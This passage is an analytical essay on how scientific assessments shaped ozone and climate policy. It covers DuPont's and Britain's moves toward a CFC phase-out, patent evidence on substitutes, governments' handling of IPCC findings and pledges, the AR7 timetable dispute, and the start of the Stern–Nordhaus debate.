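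The European producers ICI, in Britain, and Atochem, in France, could read the same assessments as DuPont, but they still had an aerosol market to defend, and they lobbied their governments against deep cuts. This suggests that a company's commercial position affected what it did with the science. Smith (1998), in an ethical analysis of DuPont's conduct from 1975 to 1995, finds that the company consistently put its shareholders first while its reading of the facts changed. On this view, science did influence DuPont, chiefly by changing what managers expected governments to do. This interpretation best fits both the long resistance and the sudden reversals, although it leaves open whether Steed and McFarland would have prevailed if DuPont had expected only losses from controls.

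### How firms set the pace after 1987

Falkner thinks DuPont's 1988 decision was more than a response to the Trends Panel. The panel's report did not recommend any policy, and DuPont could have argued, as most CFC users did, that the Montreal Protocol was already a reasonable precaution. By accepting a complete phase-out, DuPont made it seem technically possible to governments and could expect more influence over the timetable.

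Governments then revised the treaty several times, agreeing at London in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 and at Copenhagen in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. Falkner argues that the choices of individual industries largely determined how quickly governments could phase out the chemicals. Electronics firms used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and chemical companies warned that it would be especially hard to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner announced a substitute cleaner made from natural materials. Other firms redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

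Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners mostly waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept rising until 1990. In 1993, about 140 million American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs for servicing. DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs in 1994, but the US government, which had been pressing for a faster phase-out, had to ask it to continue for another year. Governments were slower to restrict HCFCs. In 1995 they set a phase-out date of 2020 but let industrial countries use HCFCs to service old equipment until 2030.

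The treaty's technology panel, which included industry experts, passed what firms knew on to governments. In 1989 it reported that countries could cut the controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. In 1991 it thought that virtually all use could end between 1995 and 1997, a range that included the Copenhagen date. In the worked example's terms, these reports lowered governments' estimates of *c*, the abatement cost, while the atmospheric scientists' reports raised their estimates of *p*, the probability of harm.

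AT&T announced its cleaner after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, when every large user could see that CFC supplies would shrink. So Falkner's evidence does not show that the firms acted independently of the treaty, and he does not claim that it does. Judging how much of the new technology resulted from the treaty requires knowing what chemists were doing before 1987.

### Counting patents before and after the treaty

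Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted how many American patents and scientific articles mentioned them each year. Before 1987 there were few, and the trend was flat. If industry had solved the problem before the talks, most of the patents and articles should date from those years.

The counts rose steeply after the signing, but research in general might have been growing. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She also analysed the wording of the documents to allow for differences between the chemicals. Relative to this group, patents on substitutes rose by 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which weighted the comparison chemicals so that together they matched the substitutes' record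 before 1987, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower figures mean that patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua finds that patents rose gradually, with no spike when governments signed the treaty, and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that firms had not finished their inventions earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable. If they had, she argues, they would have rushed to file as soon as governments signed, since a rival could otherwise patent first.

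That delay also makes the cause less clear. The Trends Panel's report and DuPont's phase-out decision both came during it, so the patents may be partly a response to these events. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure could explain the increase and found similar growth for chemicals not used in consumer appliances. Firms may still have been reacting to the new science, or to the stricter rules they expected to follow from it. The choice of chemicals may also matter, because 12 of the 14 came from a December 1988 industry study that probably favoured compounds companies were already pursuing.

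Dialogue Earth argues the opposite, that existing technology made the treaty possible. It notes that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Dugoua accepts that chemists had long known of such compounds, but they lacked a cheap way to produce them in bulk, enough knowledge of their toxicity, and equipment designed to use them. DuPont's spending fits her account, since the company committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more in two years than in its entire earlier programme.

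### Which came first, the agreement or the low cost?

Economic models of treaties generally predict that countries agree to cut emissions only when cutting is cheap. Low costs do largely explain the first cuts under the Montreal Protocol. According to Andersen and colleagues, cosmetic and convenience aerosols still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by the damage they do. Americans had given up these aerosols a decade earlier at little cost. Recovering and recycling CFCs was also cheaper than buying new chemicals. Countries could therefore make a large part of the 50% cut with methods they already had.

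The rest was expensive in 1987 because refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals. In 1988 the industry did not expect to produce HFC-134a commercially before 1993. Dugoua argues that governments agreed because they expected costs to be manageable, and that the treaty then induced the research that made them so. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members helped by making the controls credible to investors. A year after that forecast, DuPont said it would begin production by the end of 1990. Car makers also sped up production by jointly promising to adopt HFC-134a before regulators had approved it, which gave producers the confidence to invest earlier than the treaty required.

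Most of the eventual savings came from outside the chemical industry. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15% of former uses switched to fluorinated substitutes, and that other technologies, tighter containment and doing without accounted for the rest. Dugoua's patent counts leave out much of this, so they may understate the treaty's effect. Low costs made the 50% cut possible. That cut and the new science of 1987 and 1988 gave firms a reason to reduce the cost of a complete phase-out.

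## The European Community's resistance to CFC controls and its reversal in 1988–1989

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had opposed deep CFC cuts in the treaty talks and had large British and French producers to protect. By 1989 its factories made more than a third of the world's CFCs. Yet in March 1989, eighteen months after signing a treaty to halve CFC production, its twelve governments agreed to end production entirely. The Community is therefore the most likely case in which scientists might have persuaded a reluctant party on ozone.

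### Limits that cost little

West Germany pushed early for controls. In December 1978 it hosted a conference in Munich at which the governments present, including Britain's and France's, unanimously recommended cutting CFC releases as a precaution. It then asked the Community's environment ministers for a 30% cut in CFC use in aerosols by the start of 1981. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1979)242* (1979) proposed the same cut with a deadline one year later, and a ban on adding production capacity. The ministers agreed to both measures in March 1980.

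Kupferberg (1994), in *Fixin' a Hole*, calls these early measures futile, largely because they covered only two CFCs and only in aerosols. In fact the capacity limit applied to every use of the two chemicals, but it did little to hold down production because the factories had so much spare capacity.

The European Commission itself gave the figures in a paper for the treaty talks, *Some Observations on the Alternative control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985). Community plants were running at about 65% of capacity, so output could rise by more than half before reaching the limit. If demand outside aerosols kept growing at its recent rate while aerosol sales and exports stayed flat, output would reach the limit around 2000. The Commission wanted every country to adopt this limit and a 30% aerosol cut. Community members had already made that cut, and their producers would have had nothing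 new to do for about fifteen years.

The Toronto group, a rival bloc that included the United States, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland, also proposed measures that its members had mostly taken already. It offered each country a choice of four packages. Three would have cut CFCs in aerosols by 70% or more, and the fourth would have cut total use by 20%. The United States had given up most CFC aerosols by 1978.

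The Commission attacked the Toronto plan on scientific grounds, calling it "a multi-option to disaster". UNEP's scientists had recently concluded that total ozone would change little for decades unless CFC production rose several-fold. Between 1976 and 1983, the main Western and Japanese producers' sales for aerosols had fallen from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, while sales for other uses had risen from 318,000 to 433,000. If aerosol sales stayed at their 1983 level and other sales grew by only 3% a year, production would reach nearly three times its 1983 level before 2030.

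The arithmetic was sound, and controls on aerosols alone would not have worked for long. The Commission also thought that world capacity could safely rise to about 55% above current production, which was defensible given the forecasts of early 1985. So the Community was using the shared science, rather than rejecting it, to argue for the type of control that suited its producers. It disagreed with the Americans about how much expense a margin of safety justified.

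### The split among members and the compromise of 1987

Kupferberg describes a lasting division among Community governments, in which West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands defended strict environmental standards while British governments opposed them as a threat to competitiveness. On CFCs, France sided with Britain. British industry had a particular reason to resist limits on production. Michael Stern, a Conservative MP whose Bristol constituency included a CFC plant, explained to the Commons in July 1988 that Britain made a lot of CFCs, used few and exported most of the rest (Hansard, 1988).

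The Community's environment ministers settled their position by consensus, which helped the reluctant governments. According to a note in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a committee of the past, present and future chairs drafted that position. Once Britain had rotated off, the committee could support stricter controls, but British ministers could still block them in the full group.

In a debate of October 1988, also in Hansard (1988), Lord Cranbrook, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into the Montreal Protocol, described it as a compromise. The Toronto group had wanted to ban aerosol propellants and the Community had wanted to control production. The Protocol limited both production and consumption, whatever the use, and its 50% cut went far beyond anything the Community had offered in 1985. In return, the Community could count its members' consumption as a single total. Producers everywhere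 could also make extra CFCs for developing countries, and Labour's environment spokesman, Allan Roberts, complained that production therefore had to fall by only 35%.

Roberts also accused British ministers of arguing inside the Community for a smaller cut than their partners wanted. Colin Moynihan, a junior environment minister, denied this but confirmed that Britain had wanted the treaty to take effect only after 90% ratification. Roberts said that condition would have given the Soviet Union a veto. Moynihan's admission is better evidence than his denial because he had nothing to gain from making it.

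No new international assessment appeared between the start of formal talks and the signing, although in 1987 UNEP had scientists compare model predictions for different CFC controls. Bargaining probably explains this first concession better than scientific assessment does.

### How Britain came to accept an 85% cut

Nearly six weeks after the signing, the environment minister Lord Belstead told the Lords that the latest evidence pointed strongly to CFCs as a cause of the Antarctic hole, but that "the global implications are still unclear" (Hansard, 1987). This was a fair summary of the science at the time. He had asked for a new assessment from the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, a panel of independent British experts who advised his department. ICI had an observer on the panel, according to another answer in Hansard (1987).

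The group released its summary on 14 June 1988, three months after the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings. The group was now virtually certain that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and it also implicated them in ozone losses elsewhere, including over Britain. Its models predicted that chlorine in the stratosphere would double within 50 years even under the Montreal Protocol. The world would have to cut CFC emissions by 85% to hold chlorine at its present level. A later answer in Hansard (1988) gives separate figures of 77% for CFC-11 and 85% for CFC-12.

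The 85% figure was useful to ministers because it linked a specific cut to a stated result, but they still had to choose which result to aim for. Holding chlorine steady would prevent further damage but leave enough chlorine to open the Antarctic hole every spring. Only a complete phase-out would let chlorine levels slowly decline.

The Commons Environment Committee recommended an 85% cut, and Cranbrook's committee also wanted a stronger treaty, but the government did not commit itself. On 12 July Moynihan told the Commons that the first priority was to bring the existing treaty into force, and eight days later he was still waiting to study the full scientific report (Hansard, 1988). Officials were also cautious in their memorandum to Parliament explaining a Community document. They called CFCs "a probable cause" of ozone depletion, while the document itself treated it as established that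 continued emissions would probably do significant damage.

The July debate gives some idea of ICI's influence. Gordon Oakes, the Labour member for the area where ICI ran Britain's largest CFC plant, said the ozone hole might have existed unobserved for a million years, although the British Antarctic Survey had measured much more ozone there in the 1960s. Oakes conceded that the industry itself now accepted the case against CFCs, but he and others relayed ICI's argument that substitutes would take time. The company was running a pilot plant for them and would have 200 scientists and technicians on the work by 1990, but toxicity tests would take at least five years.

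By October ICI had gone further and called for an urgent review of the treaty aimed at phasing out CFCs. DuPont had announced in March that it would withdraw from CFCs, and Roberts thought ICI was "fighting desperately to catch up".

On 27 September Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister and a former research chemist, spoke to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, about the dangers of ozone depletion and global warming. Lord Kennet, a former environment minister, said she had shown for the first time in nine years that she understood the global scale of such problems. Six days later the government published the review group's full report, and Lord Caithness, Belstead's successor, said worldwide CFC emissions must fall by at least 85%. He then wrote to the other Community environment ministers urging them to agree.

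An exchange later that month suggests that Caithness meant it, since he passed up a possible excuse to retreat. Cranbrook asked whether he would change the target because that year's Antarctic ozone loss had turned out smaller than predicted. Caithness replied that scientists attributed the difference to natural variation and that there was no case for slowing down.

But he did not change his mind about how to control CFCs. He refused the aerosol ban that Cranbrook's committee wanted and said limits on total supply were more efficient, as the Commission had argued in 1985. He also questioned whether the American ban had helped, since Americans still used about as much CFC per head as people in the Community.

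### What the prime minister's papers add

The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2016), a catalogue of released prime ministerial files, lists a minute of 7 November 1988 from Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, to Thatcher about a plan for an international conference on CFCs in London. The catalogue summarises the aim as "to gain credit for environmental leadership in controlling CFCs". The announced aims were to raise awareness and agree practical steps, so ministers hoped for more from the conference than they said publicly. This does not show that the alarm was false, because ministers may want credit for a policy they sincerely believe in. Britain also had a reputation to repair. In February 1989 a BBC programme reported that critics, especially European ones, thought the government's environmental record very poor (BBC, 1989).

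Other papers, released in 2016, record disagreement within the cabinet. In *Global Climate*, Morris told Thatcher that Ridley and David Young, the trade and industry secretary, disagreed over the least Britain could accept on the Montreal Protocol. In *Montreal Protocol*, Ridley told Young that the objective was to keep Britain's world leadership visible. In *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, Howe, the foreign secretary, advised Ridley that other countries expected Britain to take a firm lead in strengthening the rules. Their place in the files suggests that all three papers date from the months after the conference.

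In the catalogue's one-line summaries, these exchanges are about how far to go and how Britain would look, and none is about whether CFCs destroy ozone. This is consistent with the government having accepted the risk while still disagreeing about its contribution. But the summaries are weak evidence for this, because they could easily leave out a minister's doubts.

### The Brussels meeting and the London conference

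The Community's environment ministers met in Brussels on 2 March 1989, three days before the London conference. They had expected to agree on an 85% cut by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. Instead they agreed to cut CFCs by 85% as soon as possible and eliminate them by 2000. Caithness called this "a quantum leap forward". In a radio interview catalogued by Learning on Screen as *EEC agrees to phase out CFCs* (1989), he welcomed the deal as a major boost for Thatcher.

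Thatcher's office described the meeting differently in private. The next day her private secretary, Charles Powell, sent her a note, *CFCs* (released in 2016), which the catalogue summarises as "Caithness ambushed during Environment Council discussions". Caithness had spent five months pressing his colleagues for an 85% cut, but at the meeting he apparently faced a demand for more than he had come to accept.

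The summary does not identify who ambushed him. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation lists a telegram of 3 March criticising French and Dutch behaviour at the meeting, but its title refers to a separate French environmental initiative, so it is not good evidence about the CFC vote. The timing favoured those who ambushed him, because Britain could hardly veto the end of CFCs three days before opening a conference on saving the ozone layer.

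In *Speech concluding Saving the Ozone Layer Conference*, Thatcher endorsed the goal of elimination by the end of the century. She reported that thirty-three countries had already joined the Montreal Protocol and that twenty more had indicated during the conference that they would. She called science "the foundation of our common efforts".

The Community's environment commissioner, Carlo Ripa di Meana, had suggested moving the deadline to 1996 or 1997. Asked about this by reporters, Thatcher replied in *Press Conference closing London Saving the Ozone Layer Conference* that the date depended on technological progress, on which politicians could not necessarily pronounce. When one reporter objected that the needs of the ozone layer should decide the date, she answered that speeches did not produce results in laboratories. She also saw no point in legal restrictions until substitutes were on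 sale. She said ICI was spending £100 million on alternatives, and that one for domestic refrigerators was due to be in production by 1991. Thatcher now accepted the risk, but the timetable still depended on the cost of abatement, and ministers relied heavily on the chemical companies for information about that cost.

The BBC asked Thatcher that day why she had not called such a conference two years earlier. She replied, in *Radio Interview for BBC World Service (London Ozone Conference)*, that people had learned much more since the ozone hole was discovered in 1985. This is true, but the most important findings were public by March 1988, six months before her Royal Society speech.

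In May the Community took its new position to the first meeting of the treaty's parties, in Helsinki. Kupferberg reports that less than two years later the Community passed a law to end CFC production by 1997, three years before the deadline the parties had by then set.

### Evidence, substitutes, voters or pressure

The British decision of October 1988 and the Community decision of March 1989 need different explanations.

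New evidence best explains the October decision, mainly because ministers adopted the exact cut, 85%, that the review group had calculated was needed to stabilise chlorine. Voters had no reason to prefer 85% to any other large cut, and ICI was already talking about a complete phase-out. But if evidence had been the only influence, British ministers should have moved in the spring, when the Trends Panel reported, or at the latest in June, when they had the 85% figure. West Germany would also have had no reason to be ahead of Britain in 1987, since both governments had the same assessments. British ministers seem to have given more weight to a panel they had appointed themselves, although waiting for its full report also let them delay a decision.

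Evidence explains the move from an 85% cut to elimination much less well. The review group's calculations already implied that only a phase-out would reduce chlorine, and ministers had known this for months. The main new finding came in February, when an Arctic expedition warned that the air there was also primed for large ozone losses. This may have added urgency, but it did not imply a new target.

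The availability of substitutes alone did not decide the Community's policy. The Community did not drop CFC aerosols around 1980, when cheap replacements were already on sale, and it did not wait for ICI to finish its toxicity tests in about 1993 before acting on refrigeration. Substitutes may still explain the delay between June and October 1988. Ministers had the main scientific result throughout those months, while ICI went from asking for time to calling for a phase-out. Caithness did not say whether the company or the government moved first. ICI's change probably served more to remove an objection than to give the government a reason to act, but the government had consulted the company so closely that it might have hesitated much longer without that change.

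Domestic green politics would have produced different measures. Shoppers and campaigners cared most about spray cans, so a government responding only to them would have banned CFC aerosols or made manufacturers label them. In 1988 British ministers declined to do either, yet accepted a much deeper cut in CFCs that would also affect refrigerators and foam. The electoral threat also came too late to explain this decision. In October 1988 Kennet remarked that Britain had escaped the trouble with militant Greens that France and Germany had seen, and the British Green Party did not win 15% of the vote in the European elections until June 1989.

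Consumers did make the decision easier. Aerosols accounted for over 60% of British CFC use, and their manufacturers, worried about sales, planned to stop using CFCs in 90% of their products by the end of 1989. This alone would cut British consumption by more than half, meeting the Montreal target ten years early.

Foreign pressure alone does not explain Britain's actions. Britain gave way at negotiating deadlines in September 1987 and March 1989, but in October 1988, with no deadline near, Caithness was pressing other governments. The head of the American EPA had called for a total ban the week before, as a *New York Times* headline cited in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* shows, and British ministers may not have wanted to fall behind. But the United States had not settled its own policy. On the day of the Brussels meeting, a new EPA head, William Reilly, was still urging the White House to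 seek a phase-out by 2000. The pressure to go from an 85% cut to elimination therefore came mainly from inside the Community.

France's change of position is harder to explain because no comparable French papers are available. According to Kupferberg, France was blamed in 1993 for blocking tighter Community limits on HCFCs, the CFC substitutes that still damage ozone. Atochem had invested heavily in them, and the French government had a large financial stake in the industry. A government that had changed course mainly out of concern for the ozone layer would have had less reason to defend these chemicals. France may have found it easier to give up CFCs once its main producer had substitutes to sell.

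## Governments accept the IPCC's findings but pledge too little

British ministers took their 85% target for CFCs from a calculation by their scientific advisers. Governments have jointly approved similar calculations for climate, along with statements about the cause of global warming that are much firmer than anything the ozone negotiators had in 1987. But governments' climate pledges still add up to far smaller cuts than the calculations show are needed.

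### How the statement on human influence hardened

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was already certain that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and would warm the planet. It could not yet tell whether emissions had caused the warming so far, because natural variability could have produced a rise of the same size. It thought unequivocal detection was "not likely for a decade or more".

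Governments have approved a firmer statement in every assessment since. In 1995 they agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 they agreed that greenhouse gases were "likely" (in the IPCC's usage, a probability of at least 66%) to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 that this was "very likely" (at least 90%). In 2013 they called it "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that human influence was the dominant cause. In 2021 they stated this finding without a probability and approved the word "unequivocal". According to *Klimawandel* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, findings that governments have approved count as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

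Three decades of IPCC assessments did more to establish that humans were causing the warming than to change how much warming governments should expect. In 1990 the IPCC's best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 2.5°C. It is now 3°C, with a narrower range.

The worked example shows why growing certainty might change little. Suppose a government adopts the IPCC's confidence as its own *p*. If its threshold for acting is 0.5, it already had enough reason to act in 2001. If its threshold is 5, it still has no reason to act alone. The assessments after 2001 could have changed the decision only for governments with thresholds between about 0.66 and 1.

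The main climate treaties came soon after IPCC assessments. Governments agreed the UN climate convention two years after the first assessment, the Kyoto Protocol two years after the second and the Paris Agreement a year after the fifth. This timing is weak evidence that the assessments influenced the treaties, because the IPCC has sometimes adjusted its schedule to suit the negotiators.

### Moving a number out of a sentence

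In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the synthesis report that closed the sixth assessment. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* describes the session using the record of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. According to the draft, carbon emissions had to fall by two-thirds within 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C. China tried to cut this from the text but was willing to leave the same statistics in a related chart. The summary that governments approved gives the figure in a table, as a 65% cut in carbon dioxide emissions between 2019 and 2035.

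The number remains in a table, but a minister or journalist who reads only the headline statements will not see it. China apparently objected to having a sentence that others could quote. Its willingness to keep the figure suggests that it was not disputing the calculation.

Finland wanted the text to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia resisted. The approved opening statement attributes warming to human activities, "principally through emissions of greenhouse gases", and does not mention fossil fuels. Norway, a rich oil producer, weakened some of the language on cutting emissions. How these governments reached their compromises is harder to know because the Bulletin's reporters cannot enter the huddles where delegates work out the details.

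### Whether approval shows belief

A government can approve a summary without committing to anything or giving it much attention. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) counts participants from 135 countries at Interlaken, so about 60 of the IPCC's 195 member governments apparently registered nobody and accepted the report only in the sense that they did not object. Approval also does not bind later governments. American delegates approved the word "unequivocal" in 2021, but the current president, Donald Trump, has called climate change a hoax.

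But delegates would hardly have argued for two days past the scheduled end of the meeting if approving the text could not hurt their governments' interests. The harm comes later, when other governments use the text. The sixth assessment fed into the first global stocktake, a review of governments' collective progress towards their goals that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. When the review ended in Dubai in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Civillini (2024) writes in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* that the assessment played a prominent role in this result, and that Saudi Arabia has opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports in the climate negotiations.

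What governments contest is therefore better evidence of their beliefs than what they approve. The disputes that Quartz reports from Interlaken were about fossil fuels and how fast to cut emissions, not about whether people are warming the planet. This suggests that governments broadly accept the physical finding, although a government with private doubts might stay quiet because it thinks it has lost that argument.

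### What the pledges add up to

Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party chooses its own nationally determined contribution (NDC), a pledge that the other parties cannot change. Every year UNEP adds up the pledges and estimates how much warming they would lead to, as well as how much warming existing policies would lead to.

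| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if governments carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The pledge figure improved in 2025, but the new pledges themselves contributed very little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and warns that the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel another 0.1°C. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025) reports that only 60 parties, accounting for 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025.

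UNEP published its latest report on 21 October 2026. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that projected warming under governments' pledges has risen by about 0.1°C since the previous year. The rise is 0.2°C if measured from the middle of the 2025 range instead of the top. UNEP attributes it to the formal American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. Anne Olhoff, the lead author, said the change in US policy would probably add 0.1°C by the end of the century. By her estimate, the policy change accounts for most of the smaller rise or about half of the larger one.

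The revision of past emissions was also large. UNEP had put the world total for 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Its new report implies 58.5 billion tonnes. The estimate for 2025 is 58.4 billion tonnes, too close to the 2024 figure to show whether emissions have peaked.

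### Weak pledges and broken ones

UNEP measures the shortfall in governments' pledges separately from the shortfall in carrying them out. The first is the difference between the emissions cuts governments promise and those their agreed temperature goal requires. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 on the pathway that exceeds 1.5°C by the least, but the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. Even if every government fulfilled its pledges, the world would make only a quarter to a third of the necessary cut, and annual emissions in 2035 would be roughly 18 to 20 billion tonnes too high.

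Even that pathway no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. It has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, and about a 50% chance of bringing temperatures back to 1.5°C by 2100. That reversal would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

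UNEP's "implementation gap" is the difference between what governments promise and what their policies will deliver. In 2025 UNEP found that most countries were not on track even for their 2030 targets. The gap narrowed in the 2026 figures largely because UNEP removed the American pledge from its total and used a projection of current American policy instead. Those figures put warming at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under the pledges. If a country promises to cut 50 units and its laws deliver 20, it adds 30 to the implementation gap. If it withdraws the promise, it adds nothing, although its emissions are the same. Mail & Guardian reports that apart from this change, governments had made little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges.

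Governments can miss their targets or pledge too little without doubting the physical science. A government that misses its own target presumably had a reason to set it, so it more likely failed because of cost, domestic opposition or a change of government. A weak pledge is harder to interpret. The government may be free-riding, or it may accept that people are warming the planet but expect only modest damage at home. It may also think other countries should cut emissions first.

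The size of the pledge gap also depends on the goal. Governments chose the 1.5°C and 2°C limits themselves, and a higher limit would require smaller cuts. A government can accept every IPCC finding, sign an agreement with an ambitious collective goal and still submit a modest pledge, because nobody assigns it a share of the total cuts.

### The dispute over the next assessment

The second global stocktake should conclude in late 2028 and guide the next round of national targets. The IPCC is now writing its seventh assessment in three reports, covering physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (limiting emissions). Since January 2024, governments have been unable to agree whether all three should appear before the stocktake ends. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours publishing them before then, notes that governments usually adopt IPCC timetables as a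 procedural matter, without negotiation.

In October 2026 governments failed to agree for the sixth time. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended a week-long meeting in Addis Ababa with no decision on the timetable or on the budget for the rest of the assessment. This left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding crisis".

The delegates had at least narrowed the timetable to four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them. All four schedule the physical-science report for April or May 2028, so governments would approve the latest physical findings before the stocktake ends. The dispute is over when to release the other two reports, which cover how much harm to expect and how countries could cut emissions. These bear more directly on what each government should contribute, and could appear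 as early as July and September 2028 or as late as April and July 2029.

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of a later schedule. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation sympathetic to their case, reported that India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China and South Africa argued at a 2025 meeting in Lima that a compressed timetable would damage the reports. They said ministries would have to review drafts of different reports back to back, sometimes during the climate negotiations. They also said that scientists in developing countries had published relatively little for the IPCC to assess, and that the few who served as authors would be overburdened. Russia and eleven other countries supported these arguments.

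Kenya's delegate in 2024, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, told Civillini that her country's objection was meant to point out the difficulties of countries with fewer resources and was "absolutely not intended to frustrate the process". She thought a rushed report would probably be neither comprehensive nor robust. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that in Addis Ababa, eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, wanted the impacts and mitigation reports in 2029. They said that the IPCC should protect its scientific independence and avoid overloading reviewers and governments.

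The European Union, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American governments want all three reports in 2028. Adão Soares Barbosa of Timor-Leste asked, if the reports could not inform the stocktake, "what are they good for?" UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reports that nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors made a similar point in an open letter after the Addis Ababa meeting. They promised to keep working promptly whatever governments decided.

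Both sides have a fair case about whether there is enough time. Climate Analytics calculates that the faster schedule would make the whole cycle last about six and a half years, much like the previous two. But Bomzan points out that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, so they would have less than three years to write. She also notes that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even the fastest option would deliver the impacts and mitigation reports after that, though before ministers met to draw conclusions.

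### Capacity or delay

Some delegates suspect that the stated reasons conceal a wish to avoid pressure. After a 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, three of them said that China and some other high-income developing countries feared the findings would increase demands on them to cut emissions, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The delegates were anonymous and may well have been on the other side of the dispute, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought. The suspicion fits Saudi Arabia's record of resisting IPCC findings in the negotiations, but it fits Kenya less well because Kenya has no large fossil fuel industry to protect.

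A better test is whether governments change position when someone offers to solve the problem they cite. In Addis Ababa, Zambia proposed keeping the 2028 deadline with safeguards for developing countries, such as more support and more time between reviews. Tanzania, which had backed the slower side in Lima, took a position similar to Zambia's, and Tunisia, another former supporter of that side, called for compromise. These governments' worry about capacity was probably sincere. India, Saudi Arabia and Russia did not change their positions. A shortage of scientists would also be an implausible objection from Russia, although it could still object on grounds of independence.

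The test is imperfect because nobody had secured the safeguards. One proposal was to pay for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. The IPCC's secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, and governments did not adopt it because the budget talks had also stalled. A government that refused to rely on promised support may therefore have been acting in good faith. Small delegations struggled at the meeting itself, which ran so late that some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave for their flights before it ended.

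The least developed countries objected to the delay as a group, which is nonetheless strong evidence against the claim that a later schedule serves poor countries in general. They have some of the smallest research budgets and delegations, so a rushed schedule should hurt them most. They were particularly concerned about the reports on impacts, adaptation and finance.

The argument continued at the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. According to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026), Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for the stocktake, while Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and resources to include scientists from developing countries.

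The funding crisis eased the following month. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments resumed the suspended session online and agreed a budget for 2027, so the authors can continue their work. They put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that governments would have to decide by the end of 2026 for all three reports to be published in time for the stocktake.

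## Same climate science, different estimates of the damage: Stern and Nordhaus

Governments are still disputing the dates of the IPCC reports on the harm from warming and the cost of limiting it. Economists have long disagreed about both the harm and the cost, even when they start from the same physical findings. The best-known dispute began in October 2006, when the British Treasury published a review by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Stern called for deep emissions cuts immediately. William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, wanted modest cuts that would grow over the century. Both economists relied on the range of warming that the IPCC considered likely.

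### Two carbon prices

Stern estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, or perhaps 20% if wider risks were counted. He put the cost of avoiding the worst of it at about 1% of output a year. He recommended holding greenhouse gases between 450 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent. Staying within even the upper limit would require cutting world emissions to about 25% below their 2006 level by 2050.

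In *A Question of Balance* (2008), Nordhaus used DICE, his model of the world economy and climate, to recommend emissions cuts of 15% at first, 25% by 2050 and 45% by 2100. These cuts were relative to emissions without any policy, so his 25% was a much smaller cut than Stern's. With these cuts, the planet would be about 2.6°C warmer in 2100 than in 1900.

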